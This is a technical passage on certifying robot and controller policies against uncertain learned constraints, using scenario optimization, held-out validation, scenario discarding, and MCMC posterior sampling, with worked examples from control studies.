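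In convex problems, the designer can save time by looking only at scenarios with nonzero multipliers, but this is unsafe without convexity. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the right because one sampled map blocks a shorter route on the left. The scenario has a multiplier of zero because the robot's path never comes near the blocked place, but without that scenario the robot would have gone left. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) also notes that such inactive constraints may be needed to reproduce the solution.

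### Building the small group during training

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by keeping the group small from the start. The method begins with an initial policy and an empty training set. It repeatedly finds the scenario that the policy violates most, adds it to the training set, and retrains, until the policy satisfies every scenario outside the training set. The designer then applies the 2024 bound with k equal to the size of the training set.

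The same kind of loop solves large scenario programs by adding violated constraints, but here it also produces the certificate. If it stops after adding ten of 1,000 scenarios, the bound is 3.8% at β = 10⁻⁶, after ten training runs instead of a thousand. Each run can start from the previous network. Any training algorithm can be used, even one that isn't consistent, because the loop supplies the necessary structure. The designer may also stop early, as long as they add to k the number of scenarios outside the training set that the policy still violates.

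Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with approaches that hold back part of the data for testing. Each method used 2,000 simulated final states of an oscillator to construct a region likely to contain the next one. When the certificates were equal, Pick-to-Learn's region was typically more than 10% smaller, because it could use all the data both to construct the region and to certify it. This advantage matters most when data are scarce, such as when each sample is a patient or a test drive.

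### Testing the finished policy

Posterior samples are different because the designer computes them. The demonstrations D are scarce, but the posterior already uses all of them. Drawing another thousand hypotheses for a test takes computing time but does not reduce the number available for training.

The test itself is simple. The designer finishes the policy, draws K new hypotheses and counts the number v that the policy violates. If the draws are independent samples from the posterior, v has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of ε that solves

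Σ_{i=0}^{v} C(K, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(K−i) = β

The policy's violation probability is at most this ε with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the validation samples. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) states this result for posterior samples and any control law that uses only past observations.

With no violations, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)^K = β. For ε = 5% and β = 0.001, this gives 135 samples, as in the clearance example. The number is the same for a policy with one parameter and for a network with a billion, because the network was not fitted to these samples. One violation raises the requirement to 181 samples, and two raise it to 220.

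Sampling the convex program's 7,750 scenarios took nine days. At that speed, 135 validation samples would take less than four hours. The designer still needs some scenarios for training, but no longer has to use the number a theorem requires. A poorly trained policy is likely to fail the test, but if it passes, the guarantee is just as strong. A policy trained on 30 sampled models, as one of Vignola and colleagues' policies was, could be certified this way.

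However, a zero-violation test on a small sample is very strict. A policy with a true violation probability of 3.5% meets a 5% limit, but it would pass the 135-sample test less than 1% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the designer can accept about 203 violations at the same ε and β, and this policy would pass about 98% of the time, so a larger validation set lets the designer use less cautious policies.

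The designer can also use new samples to set one number in an otherwise finished policy, such as a robot's speed limit. If slowing down never makes the policy less safe, the designer can find the highest speed limit at which the policy satisfies each sampled hypothesis, then use the lowest of these limits. This is a scenario program with one variable, so 135 samples are again enough. Ignoring the two most restrictive samples raises the number needed to 220, the same as for a test with two violations. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves the general connection between ranking held-out samples and scenario programs with discarded constraints.

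Each test must reliably determine whether the policy violates a given hypothesis. For a soft constraint, the designer usually has to estimate an expected cost from simulated runs, and the estimate could fall below the budget by luck. To account for this, the designer can count a violation unless an upper confidence limit on the cost is within the budget, and reserve part of β for errors in these limits. For hard constraints in a random environment, no finite number of runs can show that the chance of entering a forbidden state is zero. The designer can instead draw a hypothesis and one random run together, and count a violation if that run breaks the constraint. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it bounds only the probability of a violation on a single run, averaged over the posterior.

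### Sharing β among repeated attempts

If a policy fails the test, the designer will probably retrain it and try again. They have to divide β among the attempts, as with repeated scenario programs. If each test instead used the full β = 0.001, the probability that at least one of 100 unsafe policies passes could be almost 10%.

With an overall β of 0.001, allowing up to ten attempts raises the required number of samples without a violation from 135 to 180, and allowing 100 raises it to 225. A designer who doesn't know how many attempts they will need can give β/2 to the first, β/4 to the second and so on. The tenth attempt then needs 270 samples.

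Each retrained policy also needs a new validation set. Once the designer has used the old set to improve the policy, that set is no longer independent of the policy, and a network could learn to satisfy only the hypotheses in that set. Any later fine-tuning also requires a new set, because the certificate covers only the policy that the designer tested. If training returned a random choice among several policies, the designer has to test that mixture and not just its last member.

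### From counting scenarios to validation: two control studies

Lefringhausen and co-authors have tried both kinds of guarantee on control problems. Their hypotheses are about unknown dynamics instead of unknown constraints, but the bounds apply in the same way. Each scenario contains a complete model of the system, its current state and the future random disturbances. The constraint is known, but it is uncertain whether a planned sequence of inputs will satisfy it.

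Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) applied the non-convex scenario theory in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*. They drew 200 scenarios from a posterior based on 2,000 noisy measurements. They then computed the inputs that required the least control effort while keeping the system's output above a threshold during a certain period in all 200 scenarios. To find k, they removed scenarios one at a time and solved the problem again. This required a solver that gives repeatable answers, which rules out methods such as genetic algorithms.

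The solver found a plan in 81 of 100 runs. The average bound on the violation probability was 11.0% at β = 0.01, and four of the 81 plans (4.9%) violated the constraint on the true system. On a single processor core, drawing the scenarios took 900 seconds on average and computing the plan took 366 seconds, but finding k took 15,629 seconds, or more than four hours.

Validation would probably have given a better bound in less time. If a plan's true violation probability was about 5%, a test on 2,000 new scenarios would typically give a bound of about 6%. Drawing them at the same speed would take about 9,000 seconds. The 2023 paper already included a validation theorem for control laws designed without the scenarios, but the theorem required every scenario to satisfy the constraint.

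The 2026 framework replaces the search for k with separate training and validation samples. Its application is a simulated vertical farm that grows tomatoes. After 75 days of noisy biomass measurements, the planner sets the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the remaining 25 days. It must reach a target yield with at least 95% probability while keeping production costs low.

Lefringhausen and colleagues drew 400 training scenarios but did not require the plan to satisfy all of them, which they considered too conservative. They instead minimized

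(1 − ω) · average cost + ω · CVaR

where the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average shortfall in the worst 5% of scenarios. With 400 scenarios, these are the 20 with the lowest yields. A scenario that exceeds the target has a negative shortfall. If the CVaR over the whole posterior is zero or less, the probability of missing the target is at most 5%. The weight ω runs from 0, where only cost matters, to 1, where only this tail risk matters.

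The right weight ω isn't known in advance, so the method computes a plan, tests it on 5,000 new scenarios, and then raises ω if there are too many violations or lowers it if the plan is needlessly cautious. It allows at most eight attempts and gives each one an eighth of β = 0.001. Because the validation sets are so large, splitting β this way lowers the permitted number of violations only from about 203 to about 194. If none of the earlier plans has passed, the last attempts raise ω to 1.

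Lefringhausen and colleagues ran 200 simulations and compared the method with a planner that used a single estimate of the crop's parameters and ignored the remaining uncertainty. They also computed the cheapest successful plan for an imaginary planner that knew the true crop and all future disturbances.

| Planner | Runs with a plan | Plans that missed the target | Median cost relative to perfect knowledge |
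|---|---|---|---|
| Validated plans | 155 of 200 | 0 of 155 | 1.24 |
| Single estimate | 191 of 200 | 119 of 191 (62.3%) | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge | 192 of 200 | none | 1 |

The certified plans therefore had a median cost 24% above that of planning with perfect knowledge. In the other 45 runs, the method reported that it could not certify any plan. In eight of these, even the planner with perfect knowledge found no solution. A version that used only the prior, without the measurements, certified no plans.

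Each run took 108 minutes on eight processor cores, with 99 minutes spent on sampling and nine on optimization. This is fast enough for a farm that changes its settings once a day, but not for a robot that has to replan every second. When the planner updated its posterior and its plan every five days, the median extra cost fell to 14%, and again none of the 155 runs missed the target. Each new plan had its own certificate, so the 5% limit did not apply to the whole sequence of plans.

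None of the 155 plans failed, which is slightly surprising. The median certified bound was 4.0%, which corresponds to about 150 violations among the 5,000 validation scenarios, or 3%. At that rate, four or five plans should have failed, and the chance that none would fail is only about 1%. This may be luck, or the sampled posterior may have been somewhat wider than the exact one.

The experimental conditions also favoured the method. Each simulation run drew the true crop parameters from the planner's prior, and the planner knew the form of the growth equations. A real tomato variety might not fit either assumption, and more validation samples would not reveal this because they would come from the same mistaken model.

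## What to do when no policy satisfies every sampled constraint

The sample-size theorems are useful only if the solver finds a policy that satisfies all N scenarios. With a broad posterior, there may be no such policy, and drawing more scenarios makes infeasibility more likely.

### Why more samples make the problem harder

A new scenario can rule out policies but can never make a policy acceptable again. In the corridor where two rules, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, each have probability 4%, the program has no solution once both rules appear in the sample. This happens with probability

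1 − 2 × 0.96^N + 0.92^N

which is 30% for 20 draws and 76% for 50. At ε = 5% and β = 0.001, Calafiore's corrected bound for programs that may be infeasible requires 181 draws, and then the probability is 99.9%. Yet a robot that drives at 1 m breaks only one of the rules, so its violation probability is 4% and it meets the 5% limit. The chance constraint has a solution, but the scenario program almost never does.

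A program can also stay feasible but become useless. If the cost of the shortcut in the earlier routing example had no upper limit, the largest sampled cost would keep growing with N, and the robot would take the detour more and more often, eventually almost always. If standing still satisfies every hypothesis, a large enough sample may leave it as the only solution.

### Stopping at the last feasible sample

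The theorems assume that the designer fixes N before seeing the samples. The planned guarantee therefore no longer applies if the designer adds scenarios one at a time until the solver fails, then uses the last policy it found.

Calafiore's counterexample, with its two equally likely and contradictory rules, shows how misleading the bound can be when the designer keeps the last feasible solution. Suppose the first ten draws all give the same rule and the eleventh gives the other. If the designer keeps the solution for the first ten, the corrected bound gives a 4.6% chance that the violation probability exceeds 40%. The violation probability is actually 50%, and would be wherever the designer stopped.

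Redrawing samples of a fixed size until the program is feasible doesn't help either. With 14 draws, the program has a solution only once in 8,192 attempts on average, and that solution always violates half the hypotheses. The theorem still holds, because it limits how often sampling produces a bad policy, not the share of bad policies among those the solver finds. If the program is feasible with probability p, that share can be as high as β/p, which is a good reason to choose a very small β.

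A designer who wants to stop early can divide β among all the values of N at which they might stop, or test the final policy on new posterior samples. Either method gives a valid bound on the risk, but that bound may be well above the level they wanted.

### A quadrotor that cannot satisfy every hypothesis

Chou and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated quadrotor when both the obstacle and the control limit were uncertain. After a single demonstration, the quadrotor had to reach the goal from a lower starting point within 30 time steps. Climbing over every possible obstacle took more effort than some of the possible control limits allowed, so no plan could satisfy every hypothesis and arrive on time.

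One planner chooses which hypotheses to satisfy. It searches for a trajectory together with boxes in parameter space, and the trajectory must be safe for every hypothesis in the boxes. The search tries to cover as much of the belief as possible with these boxes.

The first plan took the quadrotor over all the possible obstacles but risked exceeding the control limit. It covered 69.1% of the belief. Since the possible limits on squared effort ran from 97.85 to 100, this corresponds to a peak squared effort of about 98.5. The planner also prepared four contingency plans. When a bump or torque sensor detected a violation, the quadrotor ruled out the hypotheses that didn't fit and switched to the next plan. The contingency plans covered 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the belief as updated at each stage.

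Chou and colleagues compared this planner with two others. The scenario baseline added sampled constraints until planning failed, then returned the last feasible trajectory. The optimistic planner avoided only the states that were unsafe under every hypothesis, plus a small buffer, and replanned after each violation. Chou and colleagues drew the true constraint uniformly from the belief and counted violations on the way to the goal.

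| Planner | Average violations | Standard deviation | Run with limit 98.27 | Run with limit 98.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses which hypotheses to satisfy | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Samples until infeasible | 1.30 | 1.36 | 6 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 | 4.65 | 25 | 15 |

The last two columns give the violations in two example runs. The first planner's results agree with its coverage figures, which imply no violations in 69.1% of runs, one in 17.0%, two in 7.9% and more in about 6%, for an average of 0.52 per run. A histogram of 500,000 simulated trials also closely matched these probabilities.

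The experiment supports choosing deliberately which hypotheses to give up when they can't all be satisfied. The baseline kept the hypotheses drawn before the first conflict and ignored the rest of the belief, so its choice depended on the order of the draws. However, the experiment doesn't test the scenario approach with its guarantee, because the baseline's sample size N was set by infeasibility rather than by a bound, and the convex bounds wouldn't apply to this obstacle problem anyway. A fairer baseline would draw a large sample and violate as few scenarios as possible, which is close to what the winning planner does with the whole belief.

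The winning plan was not safe by the usual standard either, since it violated constraints that held 31% of the posterior probability. If no other plan does much better, the chance constraint itself has no solution at ε = 5%, unlike in the corridor example. Better handling of the samples can't fix that, so the designer would have to change the task, the risk level or the posterior.

### Discarding scenarios

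When the chance constraint does have a solution, the designer can find one by dropping some of the scenarios. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved what this does to the guarantee for convex problems. If the designer draws N scenarios and discards r of them, the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most β, provided that

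C(r + d − 1, r) · Σ_{i=0}^{r+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where d is again the number of decision variables. With r = 0, this is the earlier theorem. The designer can choose the r scenarios by any rule, including a greedy one that repeatedly drops whichever scenario improves the objective most. The only condition is that the final solution violates all the discarded scenarios.

The proof starts with one group of r scenarios. The solution computed from the other N − r doesn't depend on this group, so if its violation probability is v, it violates all r scenarios in the group with probability v^r. The earlier theorem limits how likely large values of v are for a solution based on N − r scenarios. Together, these two facts bound the probability that the solution violates the whole group and has v > ε. Adding the bounds for all C(N, r) groups gives the formula.

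In the clearance example, d is 1 and the factor in front of the sum is also 1. For N = 1,000, ε = 5% and β = 0.001, the largest permitted r is 29. The robot discards the 29 largest values of θ and uses the thirtieth largest as its clearance.

| Draws N | Discarded r | Median violation probability | Median clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0 | 0.51% | 2.77 m |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.07% | 2.96 m |
| 1,000 | 29 | 3.0% | 2.57 m |
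| 5,000 | 203 | 4.1% | 2.52 m |
| Exact answer | | 5% | 2.49 m |

With 135 draws and no discards, the excess margin above the posterior mean is 56%. Drawing 1,000 scenarios and discarding 29 reduces it to about 15%. The clearance also varies less between samples. In 90% of them it is between 2.53 m and 2.61 m, a range about a fifth as wide as with 135 draws.

The designer may want to see several solutions before choosing r. Campi and Garatti allow this if the confidence parameters for all the values of r add up to β. In one example, they enclosed 2,000 random points in the narrowest possible strip around a cubic curve. Discarding 40 points cut the strip's width from 6.08 to 3.08 and raised the certified risk from 1.7% to 5.9%. They examined ten values of r with a confidence parameter of 10⁻¹⁰ each, for a total of 10⁻⁹. In the clearance example, dividing β = 0.001 equally among the thirty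 values of r from 0 to 29 lowers the largest usable r from 29 to 24.

When d is larger than 1, the factor in front of the sum grows quickly and makes the bound loose. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2022) removes this factor by restricting how the designer discards scenarios. The procedure solves the program, discards the support constraints, solves again and repeats. Each round must discard exactly d scenarios, so if there are fewer than d support constraints, the procedure also discards other scenarios in a fixed order. The final solution no longer has to violate every discarded scenario, but the problem must be non-degenerate, and repeated draws can again break that condition. For a policy with five features, 2,000 draws, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the older formula allows 37 discards and the newer one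 allows 50.

Both theorems assume that every program with finitely many constraints has a solution, an assumption that fails when hypotheses conflict. Campi and Garatti's proof also works with Calafiore's corrected bound, so replacing d with d + 1 again covers the cases where the solver finds a solution.

In the corridor, this means discarding every copy of one of the two rare rules. This takes a large sample because each rule's 4% probability is so close to the 5% limit. With 30,000 draws, each rule appears about 1,200 times, and the formula permits roughly 1,270 discards even after dividing β = 0.001 among all the possible values of r. Once the designer thinks of driving at 1 m, testing that position needs fewer samples. With 10,000 new ones, it would pass the test about 95% of the time.

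These results give little information about how good the solution is. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) remarks that the discarding approach lacks explicit performance bounds, although Campi and Garatti prove one for the best possible choice of discards, which is usually too hard to compute. When θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the aim is to minimize x subject to x ≥ θ, the best choice is simply to discard the largest draws. With 552 draws and 93 discards, the solution then has an 86% chance of both meeting a 20% risk limit and being at least as good as the best solution for a 15% limit.

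### Paying for violations

The designer can also let the solver decide which scenarios to violate, at a price. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present an open-source toolbox for convex scenario programs that includes this option. It gives each scenario a slack variable ζ_i ≥ 0 and solves

minimize c(x) + ρ Σ_i ζ_i subject to f(x, θ_i) ≤ ζ_i for i = 1, …, N

Here f(x, θ_i) is positive when the decision x violates scenario i, and ρ is the penalty per unit of violation. If the set of allowed decisions is closed and bounded, this program has a solution however much the scenarios conflict.

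To certify the solution, the designer counts the scenarios it violates and any satisfied scenarios that are also needed to reproduce it. This count replaces k in essentially the same equation as for consistent rules. The designer doesn't have to fix the number of violations in advance, and the sample may contain repeated draws.

In the clearance example, the solver keeps increasing x as long as more than 1/ρ scenarios remain violated. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 1/29.5, it stops with 29 violated scenarios and one that holds with equality, so the count is 30. At β = 0.001 the certified risk is 5.7%, compared with 5% if the designer had committed to 29 discards beforehand. Reaching 5% would require a count of at most 24. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) describes how a designer can explore solutions by varying ρ from zero to infinity. A designer who chooses among several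 certified solutions again has to divide β among them.

The choice of policy can depend heavily on how the program measures violations. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) uses a single slack variable for the largest violation across scenarios. In the corridor, minimizing the largest violation puts the robot at 1.5 m, where it breaks both rare rules and has a violation probability of 8%. Giving each scenario its own slack variable and minimizing the total puts the robot at 1 m or 2 m, depending on which rare rule appears more often in the sample, and it breaks only one of them.

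A shared slack variable makes more sense when a small excess is tolerable. *A relaxation technique to ensure feasibility in stochastic control* (2016) first finds the smallest loosening that makes the problem feasible, then minimizes the objective under the loosened constraint. The designer can see from the loosening how far the original requirement was from being feasible. If an energy budget of 20 must rise to 20.3, the designer may well accept the change, but the guarantee then covers only the budget of 20.3. This method has little to offer when no violation is acceptable, as may be the case for a forbidden area.

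### Violating as few samples as possible

The methods so far trade safety against another objective. Minimum constraint removal puts safety first by looking for the path that violates the fewest sampled constraints. Chou and colleagues use it when the constraints are too complicated for their box-based planner.

The algorithm builds a network of possible path segments between the start and the goal. It begins with a limit k on violated constraints, equal to the number that the start and goal already violate. It adds segments that can be reached without exceeding k, records the best path found so far, and raises k from time to time if needed. It returns a path through the network with the fewest violations.

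One experiment involved a point moving in a plane around an obstacle with a curved boundary and four unknown parameters. Using 100 posterior samples, the algorithm found a path that might collide with the obstacle at one point. The experiment also included a contingency plan for that collision. The collision would rule out many of the remaining obstacle shapes, and under the updated belief the contingency path violated none of the sampled constraints. Planning took 30 seconds, after 30 minutes spent finding the constraints consistent with the demonstration.

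The count of violated samples doesn't certify the path's violation probability, because the algorithm used those samples to choose the path. Chou and colleagues state that the sampled methods don't guarantee a solution to the chance-constrained problem. Testing the path on new samples would give a guarantee, but 100 samples are too few for a strong one. If the path violated exactly one of them, the upper bound on its violation probability would be 8.9% at β = 0.001.

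### Four ways to satisfy a belief over rules

Rules about order and time can conflict too, for instance if one formula requires the fork before the spoon and another requires the reverse. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) starts from a posterior over finitely many temporal-logic formulas and compares four objectives for the agent. A run scores +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it doesn't.

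- **Most likely:** use only the score for the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** add up the scores for all formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** add up the scores, weighted by the probabilities P(φ).
- **Chance constrained:** keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then add up their weighted scores.

For a single run with violation probability V, the minimum-regret score is (1 − V) − V = 1 − 2V, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing V. Chou and colleagues' planner also aims to minimize V. Despite its name, the chance-constrained objective rewards the agent for satisfying the formulas it keeps but doesn't require it to satisfy them all, so the violation probability can exceed δ if those formulas conflict.

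In a small example from Shah and colleagues, three formulas have probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The first two forbid a place that the third requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because it maximizes the number of formulas satisfied, so it has an 80% probability of violating the true rule. Minimum regret satisfies the third, so its probability of violation is 20%. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts whose views deserve equal weight. They consider minimum regret the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations.

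They tested three of the objectives on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order because they were stacked, which left 6,720 valid orders. The posterior came from 30 demonstrations and contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable.

An agent planning for several formulas at once has to track what each one still requires. Shah and colleagues built an automaton that does this and trained the policy with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. They ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 20,000 times in simulation.

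| Objective | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the policy that relied on it broke the true specification in half of the simulated runs. Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off between caution and creativity, and measure creativity by the number of different orders. However, at least 3,495 of the 10,215 orders from the policy based on the most likely formula were invalid, so much of its apparent creativity came from breaking the rules.

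Using three or four formulas worked almost as well as using all 25 and required a much smaller automaton. With δ = 0.3, the agent's formulas did not include the true one, yet the agent violated the true formula in only 13 of 20,000 runs. The other formulas together must have covered the missing rule. This is encouraging for posteriors whose formulas overlap, but it provides little evidence about real conflicts, where satisfying one formula means violating another.

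None of the four objectives guarantees a particular risk level. But with only 25 formulas, the designer can check each one against a finished run and add up the probabilities of the formulas the run violates. The sum is exactly V under the computed posterior, so no sampling is needed.

### Changing the task, the limit or the posterior

If even the safest policy has too high a posterior probability of violating the constraint, the designer can first consider relaxing requirements unrelated to safety. The quadrotor had only 30 time steps, and a later deadline might have allowed a gentler climb. Changing the deadline doesn't change the risk level, but the designer has to solve the new problem and certify the solution using either fresh samples or a share of β.

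Raising ε is simple but may help less than expected. In the corridor at β = 0.001, doubling ε to 10% reduces the required sample from 181 to 89, but the scenario program is still infeasible 95% of the time. For it to be feasible about half the time, the sample has to shrink to 30 draws, which requires an ε of 27%. Discarding scenarios could have kept ε at 5%. For the quadrotor, raising ε may be the only way to fly the task as given, and the designer would have to accept a risk of about 31% on the first plan.

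The designer can also use the conflicting scenarios to decide what to ask the expert. By Helly's theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. A designer with five decision variables can therefore trace the conflict to at most six hypotheses, even in a sample of thousands. In the corridor example, the conflict involves just two hypotheses, and a demonstration that passes at 1 m or 2 m would rule out one of them. New demonstrations change the posterior, so the designer has to draw new scenarios. The quadrotor learned from its own violations instead, which is acceptable only where a violation does little harm.

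The agent can also refuse to act, as the vertical-farm planner did when it couldn't certify a plan. Refusing keeps the original risk level, and the user knows that no certified policy is available. Refusing is safe only if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot that can wait at its charging station for more demonstrations. A quadrotor in the air needs a fallback such as hovering or landing, and the designer must also check that fallback against the posterior.

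## Samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo

The sample-size theorems and the validation test all assume N independent draws from the posterior p(θ | D). A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) random walk over constraint hypotheses, like the one in BICRL, violates this assumption because it approaches the posterior only gradually and its successive draws are similar or identical. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) mentions MCMC only as something that can make scenarios more complex to generate. Lefringhausen and colleagues reduce both problems in their control studies, then assume that the remaining draws are independent samples from the posterior.

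If the chain hasn't converged, the guarantee applies to a distribution other than the posterior. If the draws are dependent, N of them contain less information than N independent draws.

### Draws from nearly the right distribution

Suppose first that the designer runs a separate chain for every scenario and keeps only its last draw. The draws are then independent, but they come from a sampling distribution q that may differ from the posterior p. The scenario theorem still holds for q, so with probability at least 1 − β, the policy's violation probability under q, V_q(π), is at most ε.

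The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. One such event is "θ is a hypothesis that π breaks". Therefore

V(π) ≤ V_q(π) + TV(p, q)

This inequality follows from the definition of total variation distance alone and isn't a published scenario theorem. Because the distance bounds the difference in probability for every event, the inequality holds for all policies simultaneously, including one the designer chose after seeing the samples. That policy's posterior risk is then at most ε + TV(p, q), with the same confidence parameter β.

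If the distance is 2%, the 135 draws in the clearance example guarantee a risk of at most 7% instead of 5%. To get back to 5%, the designer has to aim for 3% under q, which takes 227 draws.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) has a similar result, in which a shift of ρ in total variation adds ρ to the failure probability and leaves the confidence in the calibration data unchanged. For a finished policy, the designer can use a smaller distance. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) compares only the distributions of the robot's cost in simulation and in reality. Its correction can overstate the risk, because a shift sometimes makes the real system safer than the simulated one. A sampler that spreads its draws too widely may have the same effect.

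The usual way to reduce TV(p, q) is burn-in, discarding the first part of each chain. Burn-in doesn't help if the chain converges to the wrong distribution. In their glucose study, Lefringhausen and colleagues note that solving the patient's equations numerically slightly changes the chain's long-run distribution, although they expect the effect to be negligible. The same would happen in BICRL if the planner only approximated the values.

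### Adding the error to β instead

The designer could also leave ε alone and increase β. If q is within distance δ of the posterior, each draw from q can be paired with an exact posterior draw so that the two differ with probability at most δ. All N pairs agree except with probability at most Nδ, and when they agree, the solution is the one that exact draws would have given. Therefore

P { V(x_N) > ε } ≤ β + Nδ

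This is nearly always the worse choice for independent draws. With δ = 2% and N = 135, the right-hand side is 2.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Keeping Nδ below 0.001 requires δ below 0.0000074, and at that δ the first method raises the risk level only from 5% to 5.0007%. The second method is useful when the draws are dependent, because the scenario theorem then doesn't hold for q either.

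### A missed explanation

Total variation distance is small only if the chains have visited every explanation that has substantial posterior probability. Suppose an expert always passed an obstacle on the right, at a distance. One explanation, with posterior probability 90%, is the clearance rule, where θ is normally distributed around 2.0 m. The other, with probability 10%, is that everything to the left of the obstacle is off limits. A new task requires the robot to reach a goal on the left.

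To move between these explanations, the walk may have to pass through hypotheses that fit the demonstrations badly, so every chain might stay in the first explanation it reaches. More demonstrations can make this worse. In the earlier corridor with cells A and B, the walk left "only A" about once in 590 proposals after three detours, but would leave about once in 350,000 after six.

If all the scenarios are clearance rules, the robot plans to pass on the left at clearance x. Its posterior risk is

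V(x) = 0.9 · V_q(x) + 0.1

because the second explanation forbids the left side at any clearance. With 135 draws, V_q is typically about 0.5%, so the true risk is 10.5%. In the worst case that the certificate allows, V_q is 5% and the true risk is 14.5%. The distance between p and q is 10%, so the inequality gives 15%, which is nearly exact.

Drawing a million scenarios would not bring the risk below 10%. Testing the policy on new draws from the same chains would not either, because those draws would also be clearance rules. Both steps would make the certificate look stronger without reducing the error.

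### What the diagnostics miss

Practitioners usually use a few diagnostics to decide whether a chain has run long enough. R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the two are similar. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give an average with the same variance. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, tested both on a target with two equally probable, well-separated parts. Four chains started in the same part and never left it during 20,000 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R̂ was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858. These values easily meet the typical thresholds of an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 200, even though the chains missed half of the target.

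A stricter version of R̂ has the same problem. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018), five chains that all started in one of two modes met a threshold of about 1.0016 after 4,100 steps, though none had reached the other mode.

Estimates from the chains can also be biased even when the effective sample size is large. In the example with the obstacle, the chains put the probability of the second explanation at zero, but it is 10%, so the squared error is 0.01. An estimate from n independent posterior draws would have an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 / n, which equals 0.01 at n = 9. For this question, the chains' output is therefore about as accurate as nine independent draws, whatever effective sample size the software reports.

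Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of diagnostics can certify convergence when the hypotheses are continuous. For m diagnostics that compare averages, the proof divides the hypotheses into m + 2 groups and moves probability between them. Keeping the m averages and the total probability unchanged gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns, so there is always some shift that the diagnostics can't detect. A suitable chain that starts from the shifted distribution passes every check at every finite time without having converged. Its error shrinks with each step, however, so the theorem alone doesn't show that undetected errors are large, and the experiment with two modes is more worrying in practice.

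Some convergence checks use the target density as well as the draws. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes four chains that were stuck in one mode, though R̂ again indicated convergence. A check that used both reported that the chains had missed 88% of the distribution. This kind of check may be difficult for constraint posteriors because it needs p(D), the total over all hypotheses, which MCMC was meant to avoid computing.

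### Many dispersed starts

R̂ is much more useful if the chains start far apart, since chains in different modes then disagree. If a random start leads to the second explanation with probability 10%, four chains all miss it with probability 66%, while 66 chains all miss it with probability 0.1%. This 10% depends on the starts and the sampler, not on the explanation's posterior probability, so very few starts may lead to an explanation with substantial posterior probability.

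In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) compute R̂ for every pair of chains and connect the pairs that agree. Separate groups of connected chains then suggest separate modes, whereas a single R̂ for all the chains would show only that something was wrong. To have two chains in each of M modes, the designer needs at least 2M chains, and usually many more. If a chain is equally likely to end up in any of ten modes, an average of 2.7 chains out of 20 will be alone in their mode, compared with 0.12 out of 60. If all the chains agree, each may have explored every mode, or they may all have explored the same one.

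The designer can also search for the modes first. A particle physics study, *Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics* (2023), finds them by optimization, groups the chains by the region they explore, and applies the diagnostics to each group. The method assumes that the optimizer found every mode. For constraints, the designer could find the best explanation of the demonstrations, exclude it, and search for the next best. In the corridor, a designer who had found "only A" would next search only hypotheses that leave A free, and would find B.

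Dispersed starts can give the modes the wrong proportions. Suppose half the chains end in the second explanation, which deserves only 10%. The total variation distance is 40%, so the inequality above guarantees only 45% at ε = 5%. A different bound is better in this case. If no hypothesis is more than M times as probable under p as under q, then

V(π) ≤ M · V_q(π)

since this holds for every hypothesis that π breaks. The largest ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, assuming that the chains sample correctly within each mode, so the guarantee is 9%. With 246 draws instead of 135, it would be 5%. Oversampling a minor explanation is therefore much less harmful than missing it, which would make M infinite.

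### Bounds on the distance from the posterior

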